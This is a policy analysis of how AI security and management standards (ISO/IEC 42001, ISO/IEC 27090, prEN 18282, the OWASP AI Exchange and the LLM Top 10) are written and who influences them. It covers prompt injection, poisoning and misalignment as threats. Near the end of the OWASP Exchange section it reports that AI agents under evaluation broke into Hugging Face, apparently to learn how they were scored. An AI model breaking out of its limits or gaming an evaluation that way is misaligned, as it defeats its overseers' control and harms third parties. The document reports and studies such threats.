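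The survey also shows that inviting a group may not be enough to secure its participation. When ISO began work on social responsibility, it invited employers, unions, consumer groups and human rights campaigners to its advisory group. The human rights representative lacked the staff and money to attend any meetings in person, and resigned. A small organisation that works on catastrophic risk could easily have the same problem.

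No newer survey by type of employer seems to exist. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that there were no more recent figures, although its anonymous sources described ISO/IEC work on AI as almost exclusively Big Tech. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition*, from December 2024, compares countries rather than types of employer. ISO's guidance gives national bodies categories for classifying the experts they nominate, so some bodies may already hold the data a new survey would need.

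### The US group and its one existential-risk organisation

The US position in SC 42 comes from a group at INCITS, an American forum for information technology standards. The April 2024 version of INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists 42 participants. About 26 are companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Futurewei (Huawei's US research company). Two are universities, San José State and George Mason, and five are federal bodies: NIST, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Security Agency, and the Departments of State and Homeland Security.

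The list contains no trade union, consumer group or civil rights organisation. (The Consumer Technology Association represents the electronics industry.) But it includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. The federal bodies may also care about catastrophic risk, since some of them deal with attacks that could kill many people. It is therefore hard to argue that the US group shuts out everyone who might raise the subject.

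OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members of this group in April 2024. That weakens the idea that the developers of the most capable models were using it to keep catastrophic risk out of the standards, though Microsoft and others with a large stake in AI were members. Google joined later, and by November 2025 INCITS's AI page listed a Google employee as vice-chair, alongside a chair from CertientAI, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. The Microsoft representative, John Calhoon, also led the US delegation to SC 42, according to his mid-2024 biography.

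The later page lists only these officers, so it doesn't show whether BERI is still a member. It also restricts access to the group's annual report, and neither version records what BERI or anyone else proposed. BERI's membership is good evidence that a safety organisation could get a seat, but it doesn't show that BERI changed the text of any standard.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and two meanings of risk

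ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Management system* (2023), is SC 42's best-known standard. It specifies how an organisation of any size should set up, run and keep improving a system for managing its AI, through policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside auditor can then certify the management system, but this doesn't certify that any particular AI product is safe.

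ISO's management standards describe risk as the effect of uncertainty, and its general guidance on risk adds "on objectives". These are the organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, regardless of who profits from the system.

The two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose a software company builds an AI system to rank emergency department patients by urgency. Tests suggest that it will wrongly send about five seriously ill patients a year to the back of the queue. Fixing the fault would delay the launch by a year and cost the company €10 million in profit. Its lawyers expect damages of only about €1 million, since families will rarely be able to trace a death to the software. If the company's only objective is profit,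 it gains about €9 million by launching now. If the question is the risk to patients, the company should fix the system first, because the lost profit doesn't make that risk any smaller.

ISO's definition doesn't force the company to launch, because the company could make patient safety one of its objectives and reach the same answer as the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires it to assess the consequences of its AI for individuals, groups and society, so the common complaint that the standard looks only at the organisation is overstated. But the company largely decides how much weight to give those consequences, whereas under the Act it can't choose whether patients' health matters.

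This difference mattered when JTC 21 needed a standard for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pressed hard for ISO/IEC 42001. The motive is easy to understand, since a company that already followed the standard would have had little more to do to comply. Janczarski, the standard's editor, also became JTC 21's editor for quality management.

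The opponents argued that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. They also objected to the standard's definition of risk, which the same expert thought would let companies weigh profit against human rights. JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own project and go through the text line by line, keeping the international wording only where it suited the Act. When the European Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, it cited the two meanings of risk and the different overall objectives of the two management systems.

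The mismatch has other explanations besides corporate influence. SC 42 approved the project in October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the drafters could not have written it to fit the Act. They also inherited the definition of risk, because ISO expects its committees to use a common one. According to the expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until JTC 21 looked at it as part of a regulation. That may be because of who took part, but it may also be normal when engineers use a standard definition for an ordinary management standard.

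The outcome is evidence against the strongest version of the crowding-out claim. Large companies reportedly wanted the international text, and one of their employees was editing the European one, but they still did not get their way. Their opponents could cite a law in support of their position, which someone who wanted SC 42 to cover catastrophic risk could not do.

### How international text reaches Europe

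The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC allow the European bodies to use international standards without repeating the work. Under both agreements, one side can lead a project while the other follows it, and the two can vote on the same draft in parallel. The European bodies can also adopt a finished international standard, with or without changes. Once they do, their national members must adopt it too and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

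Europe adopts many of its standards from international bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a December 2023 report that found 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted from IEC. These figures cover every subject from screws to electrical equipment, so they don't predict how much AI text Europe will adopt, but they show that adoption is normal and that a committee that wants to write its own text is making an exception.

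Corporate Europe Observatory reads the agreements as giving international standards precedence, but the clause it quotes gives "appropriate priority" to cooperation with ISO provided that international standards "meet European legislative and market requirements". JTC 21's decision on ISO/IEC 42001 fits that condition well. In 2022 SC 42 set up a group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two committees could develop jointly under the Vienna Agreement.

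International standards often need changes before they can support a European law. The anonymous expert who sat on both committees said that SC 42's standards contain too few requirements for this purpose, and blamed lobbying by technology companies, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". This is one person's account, and even without lobbying, a voluntary standard for every kind of organisation in the world would probably contain more recommendations than one that supports a law.

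People who sit on both committees also carry ideas between them. Interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts in JTC 21 would say they were about to discuss a file in SC 42, which excluded anyone who could not attend SC 42. ETUC and Small Business Standards can follow SC 42 through their liaisons, but Camille Dornier of BEUC pointed out that taking part in both committees would require double the resources.

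European countries can still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 despite the Commission's decision. Slovenia, for example, published it as a national standard in October 2025. Companies anywhere can seek certification, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

### Whether a standard without named threats can leave one out

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves its users to identify almost every specific threat, so it is hard to accuse it of singling out catastrophic risk for omission. An annex lists a few general sources of risk to consider, such as the level of automation. The standard contains no instruction to check whether a model could help build a biological weapon, or to check for fake invoices. Both threats could be missing without anyone having rejected a proposal to include them. The standard has a legitimate reason to be general, since a dentist's office and a frontier AI developer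 can both use it.

In practice, though, this generality probably favours risks that matter commercially, which a company will notice without help. The required impact assessment covers consequences for society, so it should include harm to strangers, but the company chooses the method and how deeply to investigate. Although a company can use the standard to manage catastrophic risk, it can fairly easily avoid doing so. If it documents its process well but never considers biological weapons, an auditor may have little basis for refusing a certificate.

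SC 42's more specific projects are a better test of its priorities. It has published a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems and started work on guidance for human oversight. Both concern people's ability to intervene, which is closely related to loss of control, but a specification could cover stop functions thoroughly without considering a system that tries to avoid being stopped. The business plan lists fifteen new areas of work, including AI that nudges people's behaviour and AI for devices with limited computing power, but not catastrophic risk or misalignment. Another committee, which is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090, handles some of the work on attacks on AI systems, but that doesn't explain the absence of misalignment, which can occur without an attacker.

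SC 42's scope would have allowed a project on either subject. The October 2024 resolutions record no proposal for one, so the committee had none to reject at that meeting. The next opportunity may come with AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the summer issue of USNC Current, the newsletter of the IEC's US national committee, called agentic AI the next frontier of AI standardisation. A proposal about agents that pursue unintended aims would have a better chance than one about mass casualties, because a company whose agent deletes its records or empties its bank account has a commercial reason to care.

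## How one list of threats reached ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU cybersecurity draft

Two formal standards on attacks against AI systems draw on the OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI threats and defences that volunteers write under the OWASP foundation. ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), became available on 14 October 2026 as guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. prEN 18282 is the cybersecurity draft that JTC 21's Working Group 5 is writing for the AI Act. Both committees received material from the Exchange, so finding the same threats in all three documents does not show that three groups of experts reached the same view independently.

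### From one company's framework to an official liaison

Rob van der Veer founded the guide in October 2022 and still leads it. He is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that sells software assurance. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us* page credits the company with donating the initial framework of threats and controls, so the list began there, though many others have since edited it. The *AI Exchange Charter* says the project's position is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". Anyone may copy the guide's text without asking permission or giving credit.

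At first, van der Veer was the link to the European committee, where he represented the Netherlands in Working Group 5. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board that its involvement had depended completely on him and that some participants had questioned OWASP's status. OWASP applied for a liaison in January 2024, and the European countries approved it in a six-week vote. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP could read working documents, contribute text and attend meetings. Van der Veer expected the committee to stop seeing the material as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing".

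A small non-profit concerned with misalignment could probably afford the fee. The time required is a much bigger obstacle, since somebody has to prepare text that a committee can use and then attend its meetings for years.

Van der Veer also became co-editor of prEN 18282, and a 2026 OWASP conference biography lists him in that role and as OWASP's official liaison to CEN and CENELEC. He therefore leads the project that supplies the text, represents the organisation that submits it, and helps work it into the draft. *Rob van der Veer*, a profile by his employer, Software Improvement Group, adds that he is an author for ISO/IEC 27090 and led the writing group for an international standard on the AI life cycle.

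That is a lot of influence for one person, but he still needs the working group's agreement and the countries' votes. He is also far more open about his roles than the consultants in JTC 21 who don't disclose their clients.

### How much text the Exchange contributed

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* says it contributed 70 pages to each of the two documents. Van der Veer's December 2024 slides, *AI and OWASP* (2024), give 78 pages for ISO/IEC 27090. These figures come from the contributor, which has an interest in a high number. They count the pages it submitted rather than those the committees kept, since both documents are too short to contain that many. The April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090, sold by a German standards shop as ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), has 46 pages. In the May 2026 version of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026),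 the bibliography starts on page 55. The committees must have condensed or dropped much of the material, and the totals may also combine several rounds of submissions.

The December slides also state that CEN and CENELEC adopted the content verbatim. This claim seems to describe prEN 18282, but it already appears in slides from February 2024, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024), and DIN dates the start of the project to 2 October 2024. The committee may well have copied the text into a preliminary document, but that would be little evidence of what the current draft contains.

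A year later, van der Veer (2025) told the board in *OWASP's role in standardization* that the working group had approved a text containing the Exchange's framework, and that the Commission and the EU countries had begun reviewing it on 7 February. The draft did not go to public enquiry for another fifteen months, so the text could have changed considerably by then.

In the published European draft, CEN-CENELEC took its definition of a data poisoning attack, with small changes, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so some text passed from the international committee to the European one. Tracing wording back to the OWASP AI Exchange is harder because its licence doesn't require credit. The Exchange claims on its home page to have "shaped" both documents. That seems fair given van der Veer's roles and the similarity of the threat lists, but there is no good evidence that the Exchange wrote most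 of either.

### Who contributes and who pays

The OWASP AI Exchange credits 83 people from 25 countries on its contributors' page. Its overview mentions more than 170 authors, though some may not have written anything. Many contributors list an employer, which makes a rough classification possible.

| Type of employer | Contributors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendors and trainers | 12 | HiddenLayer, Straiker, SANS Institute |
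| Consultancies | 10 | Accenture, Capgemini, Software Improvement Group |
| AI developers | 2 | OpenAI, IBM |
| Companies that mainly use AI | 10 | Capital One, UBS, L3Harris |
| Universities and public research bodies | 7 | Fraunhofer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Small firms whose business is unclear | 7 | Zenjin AI, Centil |
| No identifiable employer | 35 | |

The last row consists of 32 people who list no employer, one who lists "Stealth", one who lists the Exchange itself and one who calls himself a global community builder. Some of the other classifications are debatable. For example, IBM is also a consultancy, and one contributor in the university row also lists an advisory firm.

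Of the 48 people with an identifiable employer, 22 work for security vendors or consultancies, which can sell help with the threats on the list. The 35 people whose employers are unidentified could raise or lower that share substantially. The count also treats all contributors equally, although one redesigned a web page and another, who lists no employer, led much of the Exchange's work on the EU draft in 2026.

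The list credits seventeen people with reviewing the EU draft in summer 2026, and twelve of them have no other credit. These twelve include the only OpenAI employee, along with staff of UBS, BNP Paribas, L3Harris and Capgemini. They joined after the May draft was finished, so they had no part in choosing its threats. Among the remaining contributors, only one works for an AI developer, an IBM employee credited with mapping the guide to ISO/IEC 42001. It is therefore unlikely that the companies building the most capable models used the Exchange to keep misalignment out of the standards. But no contributor lists an employer that works mainly on misalignment or catastrophic risk either. Most likely, security specialists wrote about the attacks they knew.

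The summer review overlapped with the public enquiry, which in Germany ran until 15 July, according to DIN. The community that had supplied much of the draft's material therefore also organised a review of it. Reviewers from banks and a defence contractor may have brought a new perspective, but the Exchange does not list their proposals.

The OWASP AI Exchange's only gold sponsor appears to be Straiker, though the page spells it "Straker". Straiker sells security for AI applications and agents, and employs a contributor whom the Exchange credits with "massive editor work". The two silver sponsors are Casco, which tests AI applications and agents, and AI Security Academy, a training platform. The advertised benefits of sponsorship include visibility and a chance to take part in developing standards and regulations. Since anyone can offer text for free, sponsors are probably paying mostly for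 visibility.

Contributors may not promote commercial tools, companies or individuals, and they must disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite. These rules keep advertisements out of the guide, but they don't show whether the selection of threats benefits the sponsors. Casco, at least, might gain from a wider selection, because it offers to check agents for safety and accuracy as well as security.

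### The threats in each document

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It then lists what providers' technical measures must deal with, where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Clause 10 of CEN-CENELEC's draft has a heading for each of these, in the same order. Most of the sub-headings (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control) also repeat the article's verbs.

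The table compares the article with the three documents. The ISO/IEC 27090 column relies on *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a summary by the security consultancy IsecT. According to the summary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each.

| Threat | AI Exchange | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 | Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
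| Tampering with the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading inputs (evasion) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extracting training data | Yes | Yes | Under confidentiality attacks | Under confidentiality attacks |
| Stealing the model | Yes | Yes | Under confidentiality attacks | Under confidentiality attacks |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Defined, with a clause on generative AI | Not named |
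| Harmful code in the output | Yes | Yes | No heading of its own | Not named |
| Model flaws | No entry of its own | Largely outside its focus | Yes | Yes |

Legislators had chosen many of the threats before OWASP was involved. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws eighteen months before van der Veer founded the guide. The final Act added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the proposal to start work on the standard, published by Britain's standards body, BSI, already used the article's language for its scope. The drafters could hardly leave out data poisoning, though they could decide how a provider should defend against it.

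The mismatches in the table are more revealing than the many matches. The draft's heading for model flaws must come from the law, because the Exchange's list has no entry for them. Harmful code in the output appears in the Exchange and ISO/IEC 27090 but has no heading in the draft, which suggests that the drafters followed the article's structure rather than the Exchange's. Prompt injection is missing from the article but appears in the Exchange, ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft. The Exchange may have brought it to the committee, but by 2024 almost any security engineer would have proposed it, and OWASP's separate Top 10 list for language models ranks it first.

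The addition also shows that Working Group 5 could go beyond the legislators' list, since the article requires measures to "include" those for the listed threats. Prompt injection fits easily because it involves someone trying to manipulate the system, which is what the article's first sentence is about. A threat without any such person would be much harder to add, so the law restricts the type of adversary more than the types of attack.

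No such legal mandate applied to ISO/IEC 27090 or the Exchange. The ISO/IEC 27090 committee chose to cover security threats specific to AI systems, and the Exchange's volunteers could have written about anything. The mandate is a good explanation for the European draft's limits, but it can't explain why the other two documents have similar ones.

### The assumed attacker and victim

The European drafters took their definition of AI cybersecurity from the Act's recitals. It concerns resilience against "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". A third party can be someone with access to the system, since CEN-CENELEC define direct prompt injection as an attacker giving crafted instructions directly to the system. A dishonest employee of the company that built the system fits the definition less well.

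The draft is less clear about who the victim is. It defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and adds a note about threats causing harm "to an organization". A few entries later it adopts the Act's definition of risk, and its introduction mentions people's safety, health and fundamental rights. The disagreement over ISO/IEC 42001 has thus left both meanings of risk in one document. In practice the measures protect the system, and people benefit when an attack on it would have hurt them. A patient, for example, benefits when the measures stop an attacker from tampering with a diagnosis, but gains little when they prevent theft of the model.

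ISO/IEC 27090 has a similar focus. IsecT describe it as mainly about deliberate attacks by capable adversaries, with little on accidents, design flaws or insiders. They say it covers threats that worry the owner of an AI system but leaves out those that worry users or other people, such as the risk that a chatbot teaches criminals new techniques. IsecT updated their page after the standard was published, but some of their remarks may date from earlier drafts. The remarks are consistent with the standard's official scope, which covers only threats specific to AI systems.

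This focus excludes much catastrophic risk. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon isn't attacking the model or its owner. Tricking the model into answering after it refuses counts as prompt injection, but neither document focuses on losses like mass casualties.

The OWASP AI Exchange comes closest to the subject when it discusses a user who wants a recipe for poison. It asks readers whether they regard this as a problem, "given that they can get this from many other AI's out there". That may be sensible advice for a company with an ordinary customer-service chatbot, but it is poor advice for the developer of a model that can provide information that others can't. It also leaves the decision to the company, even though other people would be harmed. The Exchange also places the use of AI to carry out attacks outside its scope.

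### Whether "model flaws" could include a misaligned system

The European draft could most easily cover misalignment under the heading "model flaws". The Act doesn't define the phrase, and a model that has learned the wrong aim is flawed in the ordinary sense of the word. Article 15(5) can also be read as calling for measures against flaws whether or not anyone exploits them. CEN-CENELEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident requires only an event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets. An agent corrupting records on its own initiative could meet that definition.

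Other parts of the draft imply a narrower reading, in which a flaw matters because somebody can exploit it. The introduction refers to the "exploitation of model flaws", and the test that seems to correspond to this heading is called "Model or algorithm exploitation testing".

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that ranks emergency patients, and the developer has trained it to keep average waiting times short. The system learns to rate complicated cases as less urgent, because treating simple ones first lowers the average. If a patient discovers this and describes his symptoms in a way that lets him jump the queue, he is exploiting a model flaw, and the draft should apply. If nobody discovers it, seriously ill patients still wait too long, but no third party has exploited the flaw, so the developer could reasonably argue that the problem belongs under accuracy or risk management.

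The drafters seem to intend that division. They present the document as one of several harmonised standards that providers should use together, and state that it doesn't replace requirements on matters such as human oversight. The division makes sense if the companion standards deal with the problem. It is not yet clear that they will, because the agreed scope of the oversight standard lists no threats and Working Group 2 postponed its catalogue of risks.

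The clause on generative models is even less likely to cover misalignment. It takes up about a page and lacks the five-part structure of the clauses before it. CEN and CENELEC define both direct and indirect prompt injection as an attacker's act, and they limit the whole document to cybersecurity. A provider that follows the document might still catch some misaligned behaviour by accident, because one way to detect an attack is to watch for deviations from expected operation, but a system that had behaved the same way since its first day would show no deviation.

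The OWASP AI Exchange's volunteers have no such legal limits. Their section on AI agents names goal drift and reward hacking as risks, and recommends limiting an agent's access so that it can do less damage "when prompt injection or misalignment occurs". The Exchange's *General controls* treats alignment training as an unreliable defence that needs external limits as well. But misalignment has no entry in the Exchange's table of threats, and the guide analyses unwanted behaviour only when it results from manipulation by attackers, on the grounds that the guide's subject is security. The guide suggests that when an agent's reasoning is deceptive, the cause is often prompt injection or tampering with the agent's memory.

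The guide has changed since the committees received their material. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* now has sections on agents that escape their limits and on sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment. One volunteer, who lists no employer, added a new isolation control and an example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, so the threat came from the agents themselves. Because a single volunteer could add this case, it is hard to argue that the Exchange excludes the subject.

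### The benefits and risks of sharing text

Open text saves time for a committee that is short of experts. The Exchange offered JTC 21 a ready-made framework from people who understood the subject. Other standards writers can use it too, and shared terms spare engineers from translating between documents. In April 2026 the Exchange convened several publishers of AI security guidance, who agreed on a coordination effort called MOSAIC. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) argues that conflicting guidance has been slowing defenders.

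The Exchange, which is 383 pages long and growing, is also free. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the English version of the draft prEN 18282. A student or a small charity can therefore read and criticise the Exchange more easily than the standards that draw on it.

But a gap in the source can spread to everything that copies it, and agreement between the documents becomes weaker evidence that they are right. The OWASP AI Exchange says that it represents the consensus on AI security, and that its summary of the essentials is completely aligned with ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282. Since it supplied text to both, that alignment is little evidence that other experts would have chosen the same threats.

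Much also depends on van der Veer's time and outlook. He wanted the liaison partly so that OWASP's work would no longer rely on his availability, yet two years later he was still both liaison and co-editor. In his February 2025 message to the board, he proposed publicity that would present OWASP's standards as pragmatic and "not made in an ivory tower", and would draw on the debate about regulation stifling innovation. Someone with that outlook may prefer threats for which engineers already have defences. Many companies also want standards to cover such threats. There is no sign that he opposed a proposal to cover misalignment or catastrophic risk.

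OWASP could use the same liaison to offer Working Group 5 its newer material on agents. It would have to do so soon to affect the first edition, which the standards seller iTeh lists for publication on 12 January 2027.

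## The OWASP Top 10 lists and the security vendors behind them

OWASP is much better known for its Top 10 lists than for the AI Exchange, a separate project. The first list appeared in 2003 and covered web applications. By 2017 OWASP could call it the de facto standard for application security, and a new entry could lead thousands of companies to look for a fix. That year the project published a draft with an entry, A7, called "Insufficient Attack Protection", which said that applications should detect and respond to attacks. Critics objected that Jeff Williams, one of the project's leaders, was also chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold a product for that purpose.

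### The 2017 dispute

The product was runtime application self-protection, software that sits inside an application and blocks attacks as they happen. Williams (2017), in *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, replied that anyone could join the project or comment on the draft, but very few people did the work. He argued that experts had always added some threats before the data fully supported them, and that Contrast gained far more from established entries such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. He also pointed out that more than twenty vendors sold runtime protection, and took this as a sign that the problem was real. That argument is weak, because the number of vendors shows only that there is a market. His point about SQL injection is better, since a company that sells application security gains from almost anything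 on the list.

One of those vendors, Waratek, asked OWASP to remove the entry. It argued that the lack of a product is not a vulnerability and that OWASP had more suitable lists for this kind of advice. It also said that vendors should supply data, but that "no vendor should provide leadership if it appears to benefit them". Waratek may have enjoyed a rival's embarrassment, but it also expected that the entry could help its own sales.

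OWASP dropped the entry. New leaders produced the final list, OWASP (2017), and thanked Williams and his co-founder Dave Wichers in the foreword without explaining the change in leadership. They relied mainly on more than 40 datasets from application security firms and used a survey of over 500 people to choose two entries. One was "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring", which covers attacks that nobody notices. The final list therefore kept the draft's concern with detecting attacks but not its call to block them. Waratek's first objection applies to the new entry too, since it describes a missing safeguard, and plenty of vendors sell monitoring tools. The new entry was probably accepted because a survey had chosen it, so nobody could say that one company had put it there.

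The new process still depended on vendors for data. A security firm's scanner counts only the flaws it is built to detect, and one new entry was based mainly on results from source code analysis tools. But the project's only named sponsor that year was Autodesk, which makes design software.

### Who sponsors the AI lists

Steve Wilson founded the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models and first appeared in 2023. He is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security software company. In March 2025 OWASP (2025) announced that the effort had become the GenAI Security Project, one of the foundation's flagship projects. It now publishes several lists and guides. OWASP counts more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, but far fewer of them write anything.

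The sponsorship programme began in November 2024, when OWASP (2024) named eleven companies, all of which sold security products or services. The programme had gold and silver levels, and a third for companies that already sponsored the foundation. The current form, OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment*, offers only gold and silver. Gold costs $22,500 to $35,000 a year and silver $7,500 to $15,000, depending on the company's size and funding.

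OWASP announces sponsors in batches, so the table below combines OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* and its list of silver sponsors, both from mid-2026, with the companies it added in March (OWASP, 2026) and September (OWASP, 2026). The table leaves out SPLX and Lakera, which OWASP had already called alumni after larger security companies bought them. One or two of the other sponsorships may have lapsed.

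| Main business | Sponsors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Security for AI models and agents | ActiveFence, Akto, Capsule, Evoke Security, HiddenLayer, NeuralTrust, Starseer, Straiker, TrojAI, WitnessAI | 10 |
| General or network security | F5, Mondoo, Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro | 4 |
| Security for software development | Apiiro, Mend.io, Snyk | 3 |
| Other technology | ByteDance, Fujitsu | 2 |
| Unclear | Tellus Digital | 1 |

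At least 17 of the 20 sponsors therefore earn their money mainly from security. Fujitsu partly belongs in this group because it uses the project's work to develop its own scanners for language models and agents. ByteDance is the only sponsor among the best-known developers of large AI models, and no sponsor works mainly on catastrophic risk or misalignment.

At list prices, twenty sponsors would bring in between $150,000 and $700,000 a year. That is useful to a volunteer project but would be a small marketing expense for a company the size of Palo Alto Networks. The sponsors probably contribute more through their employees' working hours than through the fees.

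### What sponsors can influence

According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsorship "does not impact project governance". Sponsors get publicity, including their logo in everything the project produces, their own page and joint webinars. The project's charter does not mention sponsors, but it lists maintaining a catalogue of security tools among the project's objectives. In September 2026 the project expanded this catalogue into a directory of the market, for which sponsors' products are an obvious fit.

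The rules in OWASP's *Project Governance* are open in most respects. Any member can make a proposal, and it can usually go ahead if nobody objects within 72 hours. If a matter goes to a vote, only the board, the core management team and the leaders of individual initiatives have binding votes. The board and the core team elect the board, which appoints most of the core team, so existing leaders have considerable influence over who joins them. Sponsors cannot buy votes, though the rules do not prevent their employees from earning a role that carries one.

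Some employees of security vendors help run the OWASP project or lead its lists. Wilson sits on the project's board, and OWASP's *Core Team Member* lists Rock Lambros as a member. Lambros is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, and Zenity's co-founder praised the edition in OWASP's press release. Keren Katz of the security company Tenable co-led the separate list for AI agents, according to TechIntelPro's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI Security Risks Released by Experts*. John Sotiropoulos, another leader of that list, described himself in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) as a practitioner at DeepCyber.AI. The project's chair, Scott Clinton, has board and advisory roles at several technology companies, according to SC Media's profile *Scott Clinton*, which does not name them.

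The rest of the team is more mixed than the list of sponsors. OWASP profiles eight core team members, and only Lambros and one other clearly work for security vendors. Three work for SAP or Salesforce, which sell business software, and two work for large companies that mainly use such software. The eighth profile gives no employer. People who protect their own company's systems have less reason than vendors to exaggerate a threat, because their company pays for the defences.

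OWASP also has a foundation-wide policy, *Conflict of Interest* (2024), under which every participant should declare conflicts and step away from the discussions and decisions they affect. Taken literally, this would stop Lambros from voting on where to rank a threat that Zenity sells protection against. But the policy's detailed procedures cover the financial interests of directors, officers, employees and committees that act for the foundation's board, so they probably don't apply to most volunteers who work on a list.

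Waratek's 2017 standard would be stricter still and would disqualify several of the current leaders. It may be too strict for a field in which most specialists work for vendors. An easier remedy would be for the project to publish how each employer's staff voted, or at least how many voters came from vendors. Without those figures, nobody outside the project can tell whether the people who gain from an entry put it on the list.

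### How votes and incidents produce the ranking

For the 2025 edition, contributors suggested entries, discussed them and voted. OWASP added an entry on leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a model, partly because many members asked for it. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began and that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to affect the ranking.

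For the edition of 4 August 2026, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Software classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The incidents counted for a quarter of each entry's ranking and the vote for three quarters. The project's leaders explained that the list is meant to express a consensus, and that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the views of hundreds of practitioners.

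Suppose each threat gets one score from 0 to 10 based on the vote and another based on the incidents. A threat that scores 10 in the vote and 0 on incidents gets 7.5 overall, while one that scores 2 in the vote and 10 on incidents gets only 4. The real calculation may differ in detail, but with these weights a threat that worries the experts can stay near the top with few recorded incidents, and a common problem that they overlook can rise only partway up the list.

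Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that prompt injection would have fallen out of the 2026 top ten if ranked by incidents alone, but the voters kept it first. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh. The changes in the table come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The last column gives the most common kinds of product for each threat.

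| 2026 rank (2025 rank) | Entry | What goes wrong | What vendors sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt Injection | Text in the input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | Input filters, attack testing |
| 2 (2) | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private data reaches somebody who should not see it | Redaction and data-leak prevention |
| 3 (6) | Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs | Permission management, limits on agents' actions |
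| 4 (3) | Supply Chain | A model or component from outside is unsafe | Inventories and scanners for AI components |
| 5 (4) | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody tampers with the training data or the model | Model scanners, data checks |
| 6 (10) | Unbounded Consumption | Requests use up computing power or money | Rate limits, spending caps |
| 7 (9) | Misinformation | A wrong answer leads to a wrong decision or action | Tools that test answers or check them against sources |
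| 8 (7) | Hidden Context Exposure, formerly System Prompt Leakage | Users extract instructions or other text that the developer meant to hide | Prompt hardening, leak testing |
| 9 (8) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The searchable document store behind a model has security flaws | Access controls for document stores |
| 10 (5) | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Code scanners, application testing |

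Vendors sell products for every entry on the list, and one vendor can cover most of them. Mend.io, for example, offers an inventory of AI components, model scanning, prompt hardening, attack testing and runtime protection. Meiri (2026) summarises the list for Akamai in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* and presents the company's Firewall for AI alongside it.

This does not mean that vendors invented the threats. Companies normally develop products for problems their customers have. In September, OWASP also advertised a product directory in the same press release as the list. The main advice in the 2026 edition is not especially good for sales either. The leaders tell developers to assume that somebody will fool the model, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) concedes that much of this work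 uses methods that security teams have had for twenty years, such as giving each program only the access it needs.

The commentators still tend to interpret the advice in terms of their own products. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorisation software, told ReversingLabs that containment is fundamentally a question of identity and authorisation. Mend.io, which checks AI-written code, concludes that nobody should use the same model to write code and check it. Both may be right, but a buyer should expect each vendor to emphasise the kind of protection it sells.

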